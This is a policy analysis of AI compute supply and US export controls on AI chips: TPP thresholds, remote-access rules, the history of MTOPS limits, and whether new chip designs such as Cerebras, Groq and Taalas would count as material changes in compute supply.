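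Buyers contract for memory several months to two years before it is made. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in early August that manufacturers had settled much of their 2027 allocation, 5 to 17 months before they would make the memory. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Han's report, adds that buyers were signing three- to five-year contracts, paying deposits, and typically getting 60–70% of what they had asked for. By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in both 2027 and 2028.

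Such contracts show who has a claim on the output but not how many HBM stacks it will include. The requests behind them may also exaggerate demand, since buyers who expect to get only two-thirds of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Deposits make this less likely because duplicate orders then cost money.

Foundry revenue is closer to production but gives little warning. TSMC's results of 15 October covered wafers finished between July and September. With Epoch AI's lag of ten weeks, the chips made from them would go on sale between about 9 September and 9 December. The results came out about five weeks after the first of these chips would go on sale and eight weeks before the last.

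TSMC's revenue figures can be used to estimate how many wafers it sells. Its revenue for the quarter was $46.7 billion. If about 85% of that came from wafers, as Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 imply, and 3 nanometres made up 33% of wafer revenue, TSMC earned about $13 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 650,000 wafers, compared with 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At $22,000 each, it is about 600,000, so higher prices could account for some of the apparent growth. The estimate also includes wafers for phones, CPUs and networking chips, and it does not show how many dies worked.

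Chip designers' inventories can fill part of that gap. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of unfinished products and another $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will sell most of this stock within about three months. That assumption can fail when sales depend on a government's permission. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, and it probably meant to sell many of them to Chinese customers once it had approval to export them.

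## Why changes in hardware matter to governments and their rules

The case for tracking AI hardware rests on four claims:

1. Compute strongly affects what AI models can do.
2. Better hardware yields more compute from the same money, electricity or number of chips.
3. Governments write numbers into their rules that suit the hardware of the day.
4. Officials can see hardware changing early enough to adjust those rules.

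All four face serious objections, and the claim about acting early enough is the hardest to defend.

### Compute and algorithms

The evidence that compute matters comes mainly from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and model performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that researchers have found scaling laws for language models, protein structure prediction and several other fields. They add that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because a large training run also needs skilled engineers.

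Compute also matters when people use a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied what it costs to run AI models on standard tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed, so roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending on inference. The link was much weaker for mathematics and software tests.

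The main objection to focusing on hardware is that algorithms improve faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3× a year from algorithms, compared with 1.4 to 1.5× a year from chips' performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the combined gain.

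The 3× is a remainder, so it includes anything else that made models cheaper to run. The hardware trend that Gundlach and colleagues used dates from 2024, before most sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The performance per dollar of newly sold chips roughly doubled each year for most of the period they studied, so some of the 3× may be due to hardware.

It also applies only to running models, not training them. For training, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The top of that range can hardly last. After five years at 60×, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could complete in under six minutes.

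Compute remains important as algorithms improve, because the gains from each multiply. A developer who finds a better algorithm can still get a better model by running it on more chips. Total compute has risen by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, about as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved.

Chips are also easier to count than algorithms, which companies may keep secret. But a government that tracked only chips would badly underestimate how fast the cost of a given capability falls, so it needs at least a rough estimate of algorithmic progress too.

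### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the combined gain with a simple model. Hardware determines how much compute a sum of money buys, and algorithms determine how good a model that compute produces:

**performance = f_a(f_h(money spent))**

Here f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of more than 200-fold. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together roughly account for this. If price-performance doubles every two years and the compute required halves every nine months, the cost falls about 160-fold in four years.

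Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. Suppose three developers spend $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and efficiency then improves tenfold. With the same budgets, the first can now train a model that used to cost $100 million, the second can train one that used to cost $1 billion, and the third can train a better model than any of them could before.

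The leader therefore stays ahead, still with ten times the compute of the next developer in this example, but its lead doesn't grow automatically. Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders have pulled further ahead because they raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their improvements to themselves.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a new capability stays with the leaders. If a smaller developer's budget doesn't change, then:

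**years to reach the leader's present level = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)**

If a developer has a tenth of a larger one's budget and algorithms improve 3× a year, it needs 2.1 years to match the larger one's capability. If chips also become 49% more cost-effective each year, it needs 1.5 years. Better hardware thus gives governments almost seven months less to prepare for the spread of a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues consider this period critical, because governments and leading developers can use it to test for risks and build defences.

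The estimate assumes that everyone has the same access to chips and algorithms. Export controls are meant to make access to chips unequal. If they worked perfectly while algorithms still spread freely, the delay for a developer in the restricted country would be 2.1 years instead of 1.5. If a leading developer publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, the delay falls to almost nothing, whatever the hardware costs.

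Smaller developers can also catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives a leader hardly any advantage. But when systems compete directly, as trading systems do, even a small lead may be very valuable.

### What a training run costs

Suppose a law applies to every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that wants to complete such a run in 90 days, at 40% utilisation, needs:

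**10²⁶ ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 32,500 H100s**

At Epoch AI's price estimate of $26,000 for late 2025, these chips cost about $845 million, and they need about 46 megawatts of power. At the same utilisation, about 8,000 Rubins could do the run with 20 megawatts. The cost of buying enough chips five years later depends on how fast performance per dollar improves:

| Improvement per year | Fall in cost over five years | Cost of the chips |
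|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7× | $228 million |
| 40% | 5.4× | $157 million |
| 49% | 7.3× | $115 million |

The 40% row is probably the best guide for training. The H100s also remain useful after the run. If their purchase price is spread over a four-year working life, 90 days of use accounts for only $52 million, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

Spending contributed more than chip efficiency to the 40-fold growth in quarterly compute sales from 2023 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounted for only a quarter of that growth, which is a good reason not to forecast total compute from chip efficiency alone. But efficiency matters more for a start-up with a fixed budget, a site with a fixed power supply, or a country that can't get more wafers. They can't simply buy more compute, and many rules are aimed at exactly such cases.

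Better hardware lets more developers train models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the regulator has more runs to oversee, but it doesn't change what a model trained with that many operations can do. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach a given capability, so capable models fall below the threshold. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²³ after five years. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, concludes that they would have to keep lowering such a threshold. He expects limits on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

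### Speed limits for exported computers

An export limit on hardware is hard to enforce and achieves little once ordinary shops sell machines above it. This is a reason to raise the limit as computers on the market get faster, even though a computer that helps a country design weapons does so no matter how fast other computers are. The United States ran into this enforcement problem long before it restricted AI chips.

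In the 1990s, the US government set its export limits on computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1993, it raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999, it raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia from 7,000 to 12,300. According to the Arms Control Association, a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III reached about 1,300 MTOPS at the time, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year, three of which would together have exceeded the new limit.

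The limit rose again to 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. In all, it rose 27-fold in about two and a half years, much faster than processors improved. One reason for the increase to 85,000 was that buyers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster, so a limit on single machines no longer restricted total computing power.

Legal delays made the limits even more outdated. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain speed, and the notice in the Federal Register (2000) also raised that threshold to 28,000 MTOPS. By law, the change had to wait until 180 days after the President reported to Congress, so it took effect on 26 February 2001. The next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, took effect on 20 March, just 22 days later.

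Officials made these revisions in response to changes in the market, but they mostly considered which computers were on sale. A 1998 law also required the President to assess how buyers could use faster computers and what this would mean for national security. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the report behind the 2002 increase focused on availability and did not address several key issues.

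In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, which counted trillions of operations per second, weighted by processor design. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the President's report called the new formula easier to calculate and more accurate than MTOPS. It was also supposed to distinguish specially ordered machines from readily available ones more reliably.

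The limit went out of date even with a better formula. In December 2009, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, agreed to raise the limit. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes the American rule that followed, which dates the President's report to Congress to February 2011, 14 months after the agreement.

### Total Processing Performance

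The first broad American controls on AI chips came in October 2022, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules. The rules now define Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure behind Epoch AI's price-performance figures, as follows:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number**

Each step counts as two operations, so the first two factors give the chip's peak in trillions of FLOP/s. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The speed-up from skipping zeros doesn't count. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the figures for AMD's MI325X, and the others follow from Nvidia's specifications:

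| Chip | Peak, in trillions of FLOP/s | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 1,300 (16-bit) | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | 17,500 (8-bit) | 140,000 | 19,200 |

Rubin would score only 64,000 at its 16-bit speed, so its official TPP overstates its advantage for any work that needs 16 bits.

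The 2022 rule covered chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that did arithmetic just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test for links between chips. The main category of controlled chips now starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area) of at least 5.92, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Without the density condition, a designer could have sold the same compute as a larger number of small chips.

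Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is just under half the limit of 4,800, which also kept it below a second, less strict category that began at 2,400 TPP for some chips. Its density is only about 2.9 if its die is the same size as the H100's. But neither TPP nor density measures memory bandwidth, which is the H20's strength. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well.

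Twice, a designer cut back the feature that the rule measured and kept the one it didn't. The rule's numbers became outdated because companies responded to them, before the most advanced hardware had improved much.

### The rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, added two more thresholds: 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An exporter still needs a licence to send a chip below both thresholds to China, although a 2026 forum post on tracking compute states that such chips escape export controls. The thresholds determine only how officials review the application. If the chip is below both and the exporter meets a list of conditions, officials decide case by case. Otherwise they start from a presumption of denial.

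The BIS rule sets demanding conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, and a US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Officials can check this certification only if they know how much foundry capacity is in use.

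The case-by-case policy covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS later confirmed the 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, wherever they operate.

The two numbers fit existing products very closely. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP is only 1% below the limit. Requiring that a chip was already on sale closes the loophole behind the A800 and H20, because a new chip designed to fit below the limits wouldn't qualify. American tariff law uses TPP similarly. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% tariff, one of whose ranges, 14,000 to 17,500 TPP, includes the H200.

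In November 2026, BIS extended the controls to remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, that it couldn't legally import. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

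Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s but only 86 Rubins, slightly more than one rack. At late-2025 prices, the H100s cost about $20 million. If TPP per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, 12 million TPP will cost less than $3 million in five years. The rule will then apply to far smaller customers than it does today unless BIS raises the threshold.

The limit is also stricter for some chips than others. At 16 bits, 86 Rubins have less than half the combined speed of 760 H100s, so a customer training a model in that format gets much less compute under the limit with the newer chips.

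Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to "linked data centers", facilities that share work over a network as one system. A customer therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several connected sites. The clusters of ordinary computers around 2001 posed much the same problem.

### Seeing a change and acting on it

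New chips rarely arrive without notice, because product plans and factory construction become public well before production starts. Barnett argues that the small number of manufacturers also makes new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

Other changes come with much less warning. Nvidia's benchmark results showed that software can more than double the output of installed chips within months, and the gain doesn't appear in factory or customs records.

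An even bigger problem is how long officials take to act on what they see. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, so officials knew almost at once that a chip with the same arithmetic performance as the restricted A100 was going to China. They changed the rule 11 months later. The gap in the rules for rented compute stayed open for more than four years after the 2022 controls, even though BIS's own opinions had created it.

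Better monitoring of chips would have told officials little they didn't already know in either case. They spent most of the time writing the rule, getting agreement across government and dealing with objections from industry. Monitoring is more useful when officials have decided beforehand what they will do if a measure passes a certain threshold. It can also help them choose the threshold. When BIS wrote the 12-million limit, a forecast of chip prices would have shown how quickly the limit's reach would expand.

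### Fixed, scheduled and moving limits

When BIS eased its policy on the H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Legislators and officials can keep controls up to date with technology in several ways.

A fixed limit is the easiest kind to understand and check, but its effect changes as hardware improves. The limit of 4,800 TPP was 30% of the H100's score in 2022 and is 3.4% of Rubin's. For a country that depends on American chips, the control has therefore become much stricter even though its text has not changed. Some supporters of export controls would welcome this. But the limit stops working once the country can make or buy equivalent chips elsewhere, as happened with ordinary computers in the 1990s, so the right number depends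 on foreign supply as well as on the best American chips.

Regular reviews let officials weigh such facts, but they take time and can be superficial. The reports on MTOPS limits were a kind of review, and GAO found that one of them skipped important questions. A review also needs a set outcome for when officials can't agree by the deadline. If the old limit stays in place, missing the deadline has no consequence.

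A rule can include a schedule for raising its threshold, so that regulators don't have to make a new decision each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the packaged chip has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer transistors than a set limit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limit as 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, an increase of about 7% a year. This is close to TSMC's planned gain in transistor density of 1.2-fold over the roughly three years between its N2 and A14 nodes, or about 6% a year.

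Transistor density is predictable enough to suit a schedule, but performance per dollar is harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, with a 90% interval equivalent to a 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold gain over five years. A schedule based on the middle of that range could easily be wrong by half or more by the end of the five years.

Governments could also tie a limit to the frontier, for example by setting it at a percentage of the performance of the best chip on sale. The limit would then move without a forecast or a new decision. But if BIS had kept its main limit at 30% of the best Nvidia chip, the limit would now be 42,000 TPP, and the B200 would fall below it. As new products raised the limit, it would stop covering older chips, regardless of what buyers could do with them. Chip companies would also gain some control over the limit, since they decide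 when to launch a product and how fast it is in each number format.

The best approach depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to catch new capabilities when they first appear should follow the largest developers, so it makes sense to tie its compute limit to the frontier. That would also keep the number of regulated companies manageable as compute gets cheaper. For a capability already known to be dangerous, the limit should be based on the compute needed to reproduce it. Because that amount falls as algorithms improve, a limit that rose with the best chips would move in the wrong direction.

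A review could also start when the data cross a set threshold instead of on a fixed date. For the remote-access rule, the trigger might be a halving of the cost of 12 million TPP. At 49% a year, this takes about 21 months on average, but the actual timing would depend on the hardware. Reviewers would have had little to discuss during the slow period up to mid-2024, but the jump that followed would have triggered a review before many buyers had finished switching to Blackwell.

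## Which developments would count as a material change

A hardware development is material if it changes the supply of compute enough, and soon enough, to alter a government's decision. Three questions help to judge this:

1. How large is the gain on real workloads?
2. What share of new compute can the development reach?
3. By when?

Companies usually publish only the gain, and they tend to measure it on the workload that suits their product best.

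### Gain, share and time

Suppose buyers spend a share s of their chip budgets on a design that gives k times as much compute per dollar as everything else on sale. Compared with buying only ordinary chips, the same money buys more by this factor:

**compute bought = 1 + s × (k − 1)**

A chip design that is ten times better per dollar but takes only 2% of spending raises the total compute bought by 18%, less than the 40–49% that ordinary progress in performance per dollar adds in an average year. If the same design takes 20% of spending, it multiplies the total compute bought by 2.8, which equals about three years of ordinary progress.

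| Share of spending | Design twice as good | Design ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2% | +18% |
| 5% | +5% | +45% |
| 20% | +20% | +180% |
| 50% | +50% | +450% |

The gain has to be measured over the whole job. If a chip cuts the cost of generating tokens tenfold, but generating tokens is only half the cost of serving a request, the total cost falls by 45%, which is a 1.8-fold gain.

A new design also has to be compared with the chips on sale when it reaches the market. If ordinary chips improve by 40% a year, they will be 5.4 times as efficient in five years. A design that is ten times as efficient as today's chips but takes five years to arrive will be only 1.9 times as efficient as its competitors. If it accounted for 20% of spending, it would raise average efficiency by 17%.

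The formula applies when buyers are limited by money. When they are limited by memory or leading-edge wafers, as in 2026, the effect of a new chip depends on whether it needs those same inputs. A chip that needs no HBM and uses an older process adds its output to that of GPUs. If a chip needs 3-nanometre wafers, fewer are left for GPUs, so its gain per wafer matters more than its gain per dollar.

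### Trends, steps and changes of rate

Most new chips continue an existing trend. Rubin is much faster than Blackwell, but a forecast that extrapolates from past growth already includes a new Nvidia generation about every two years.

A one-time step, such as the move to tensor cores, raises performance without changing the later growth rate. If a new technique tripled the performance per dollar of all new chips, the immediate gain would equal about 3.3 years of progress at 40% a year.

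A lasting change in the growth rate of performance per dollar is hardest to detect early on, when governments have the most time to respond. If yearly growth rose from 40% to 60%, performance per dollar would be only 14% above the old trend after one year, but 95% above it after five years and more than three times the old trend after nine.

A new manufacturing method could count as a material change even if it didn't make chips better. If many small factories could make competitive chips without ASML's machines, export controls would fail even if each chip cost more than it does today.

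### How long EUV took

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how slowly a new manufacturing technology can arrive. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images made with EUV light. American national laboratories took up the research, and in 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium to fund it, hoping for production machines by the mid-2000s.

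ASML delivered its first two research machines in 2006, to imec in Belgium and to a research centre in Albany, New York. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, about 12 years after the research machines and more than 30 years after the first EUV images. The light source caused much of the delay. A production machine needs about 250 watts of EUV light to expose wafers fast enough. Early sources produced only a few watts, and ASML didn't reach 250 until 2017.

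EUV is probably a slow case. A new design that existing factories can make arrives much sooner. For example, SK Hynix made its first HBM in 2013, and Nvidia adopted it three years later. It therefore helps to check early whether TSMC could make a new technology with its existing equipment.

### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Cerebras, like Groq, keeps a network's weights in SRAM instead of HBM. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the largest such chip, the WSE-3. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and runs wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut it into 84 dies. A chip this size always has defects, so Cerebras builds it with 970,000 small cores, uses 900,000 and routes around the faulty ones, which makes nearly every wafer usable.

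Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, but this assumes that the chip can skip seven out of every eight because they involve zeros. The table uses the real figure of 15.6 quadrillion:

| | H100 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| 16-bit peak per mm², in trillions of FLOP/s | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 16-bit operations per joule, in trillions | 1.4 | 0.6 |
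| Memory | 80 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |

Cerebras's WSE-3 does less arithmetic than an H100 per joule and per square millimetre of silicon, but its memory bandwidth makes it very fast for a single user. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. By the roofline model, an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights can't exceed about 420 tokens per second for a single user.

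The main obstacle is memory capacity. The weights of a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit format take up 500 gigabytes, so storing them would require 12 of these wafers but only two Rubins. The wafers also exchange data at only 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the H100's link speed. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system cost about $450,000, although TSMC charges only around $20,000 for the wafer. Much of the rest goes to custom power delivery and cooling, because each wafer draws 25 kilowatts.

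Customers pay for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was originally 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI has agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems by 2028. At 25 kilowatts each, that is at most 30,000 wafers, whose combined peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 470,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped TPUs with four times that much compute in the third quarter of 2026. Peak FLOP/s understates what the wafers add to fast inference, but comparing electricity demand gives a similar result. Nvidia's Rubin shipments, at their late-2026 rate, add 750 megawatts of demand about every four months.

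Xie and colleagues put the value of the OpenAI deal at tens of billions of dollars. If it is worth $30 billion over three years, its annual value is about 4% of the yearly rate at which buyers were spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, and total spending has probably grown since. At that share, even if the deal bought ten times as much compute per dollar, the total compute bought would rise by less than 40%, and the cost estimates give no reason to expect a gain that large.

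Groq's technology has a faster route to high-volume production because Nvidia paid $20 billion to license it. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) takes the deal as a sign that Nvidia is partly betting against its own architecture. But the resulting product looks more like an addition to GPUs, since Nvidia sells racks of 256 Groq chips that work alongside Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and handle each user's cache, while the Groq chips do most of the remaining work for each new token.

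Nvidia claims that the combination delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB200 racks. That figure is for a 2-trillion-parameter model generating 400 tokens per second for each user, a speed at which GPUs can serve very few people at once. The advantage should be much smaller at lower speeds. Xie and colleagues show the same effect between two generations of GPU. The GB300's advantage over the H100 rises from 20-fold at 40 tokens per second to 100-fold at 120.

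Part of the 35-fold gain comes from Rubin itself. Nvidia estimates that Rubin alone could bring in up to five times the revenue per megawatt of the GB200, and up to ten times with the Groq chips added. By that measure, the Groq chips contribute a factor of two. Each Groq chip also has only half a gigabyte of memory, so the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit format would fill about 16 racks.

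On-chip memory therefore looks like a one-time step for fast inference, with little effect on training. The share of chips that rely on it could still grow quickly. Shafiq and Biewer cite reports from May 2026 that Anthropic was discussing a purchase from Fractile, another designer of such chips. A memory shortage also limits these chips less because they don't need HBM.

### A model wired into the chip

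The most extreme specialisation comes from Taalas, which builds one model's weights into the circuit. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. To switch to another model, Taalas changes only two layers of the chip's metal wiring. It says finished cards are ready two months after it receives the weights.

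Bajic, a co-founder of Taalas, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company's chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, at a twentieth of the usual building cost and a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the tests itself, but the speed is easy to check because the company put a chatbot online. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions. These speed results don't verify the claims about cost or power.

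The HC1's energy advantage depends heavily on how many users the competing GPU serves at once. An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, so at 17,000 tokens per second it generates 85 tokens per joule. An H100 serving a single user generates about one token per joule, so the HC1 leads by a factor of about 80. But an H100 could also serve around 700 users at once. Their caches would just fit in its memory, since an 8-bit cache takes up about 100 megabytes per user when texts average 1,500 tokens. Under the roofline model, the H100 could then generate at most about 30,000 tokens per second in total, or 44 per joule at full power.

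The HC1's lead over this ideal H100 is only twofold. Real GPUs fall short of the roofline, so its actual lead is probably larger, and larger still if the HC1 can process several users' tokens at once. But an operator with enough customers to keep its GPUs busy would save far less than the headline comparison suggests.

The HC1 also gives worse answers than the original model, because Taalas compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits. Bajic acknowledges this and says that the next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers. That generation should hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips.

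A harder problem to fix is that operators can only slightly adapt the model on a hard-wired chip, so switching to a much better model requires a new chip. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a GPU running the newest models makes up a tenfold cost disadvantage in about 2.1 years. Hard-wired chips therefore suit models that customers want to keep using for years. They also can't be used to train models.

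Their share of new compute is negligible so far, but a large company now owns the technology. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

The HC1 needs no HBM or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it on an older 6-nanometre process. AMD could therefore produce such chips without diverting many of the components whose supply limits GPU production. Of the unconventional designs, this is probably the one whose production could grow fastest, though from a very small base and only for inference.

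### Computing in memory, with light, or reversibly

Computing inside memory avoids moving the weights. In the analog version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance and receives an input as a voltage. The resulting currents add up along a shared wire, which gives the sum that a matrix multiplication needs. The obstacles are the energy and chip area needed to convert the currents into digital numbers, and small differences between cells that make the results less accurate.

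The American company d-Matrix sells a digital version, which avoids the accuracy problem. It claims its cards run interactive inference roughly ten times as fast as GPUs, at a third of the cost. Each card has only 2 gigabytes of the fast memory, so a model with 500 gigabytes of weights would need 250 cards. Shafiq and Biewer argue that such designs could greatly increase the compute available from a fixed power supply. This is plausible when serving a single user, but the energy saving shrinks when a GPU serves many users with each read of the weights. For now, d-Matrix sells very little compared with Nvidia.

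Light-based chips multiply by changing the brightness of light passing through them. In theory this takes very little energy, but the chip has to convert every input from an electrical signal to light and every result back. The American company Lightmatter published measurements of a working processor in *Nature* in 2025. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. This was an advance for light-based computing because the processor ran ordinary neural networks accurately. But Lightmatter's commercial products are optical links between chips, and light-based processors make up essentially none of the compute on sale.

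Reversible computing has the largest claimed gain and the weakest evidence. Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in Britain, plans to improve energy efficiency 4,000-fold but expects this to take 10 to 15 years. Its first test chip recovered energy in simple circuits, which are far from a processor that can run a neural network. Reversible circuits also save the most energy when they switch slowly, so doing the same work in the same time takes more silicon. They would therefore suit a developer that is short of electricity but has enough wafers.

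None of these three technologies seems likely to change the total supply of compute before 2030, but a forecast for 2040 should allow for all of them.

### New light sources for lithography

Two American start-ups want to use particle accelerators to make the light for chip lithography, replacing ASML's method. One of them, xLight, is developing an accelerator-driven laser to supply light to existing EUV machines, and in December 2025 the US government announced up to $150 million for it. Brighter light would expose wafers faster, which would raise output wherever lithography is the slowest step. Chipmakers would still need ASML for the rest of the machine.

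Substrate has a more radical plan to print patterns with X-rays, using its own machines in its own factories, from 2028. It says it can cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from a projected $100,000 to about $10,000 by the end of the decade. When it announced the plan in October 2025, it showed printed patterns but no working chips.

Cheaper wafers alone would hardly change the price of AI chips. At $20,000 a wafer and 29 working dies, the silicon in an H100 costs about $690. Cutting that by 90% would save about $620 on a chip that sells for $26,000, or 2.4%. Substrate's X-ray technology would matter to governments mainly because it would create a second way to print the finest patterns, outside ASML's control. If Substrate's 2025 patterns are comparable to those from the first EUV research machines in 2006, and it progresses at the same pace as EUV did, it would reach volume production around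 2037. Substrate may well be faster, but an X-ray machine processing wafers at an established chipmaker would be much better evidence of that than the start-up's own target.

### AI-assisted chip design

AI tools for designing chips need separate attention because they could change how fast chips improve. Shafiq and Biewer report an example that Bill Dally gave in 2026. Eight people used to need about ten months to move Nvidia's standard cell library (the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, from which engineers assemble a chip) to a new process node. An AI tool called NVCell now does the job overnight on one GPU, and its circuits match or beat the human designs on size, power and delay. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

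Investors expect large gains too. Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that aims to automate the entire chip design process, has raised $335 million and is valued at $4 billion. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, built AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the parts of a chip. Outsiders found AlphaChip hard to evaluate. Google reported in 2021 that it matched or beat human engineers, but researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that conventional software often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an essential training step.

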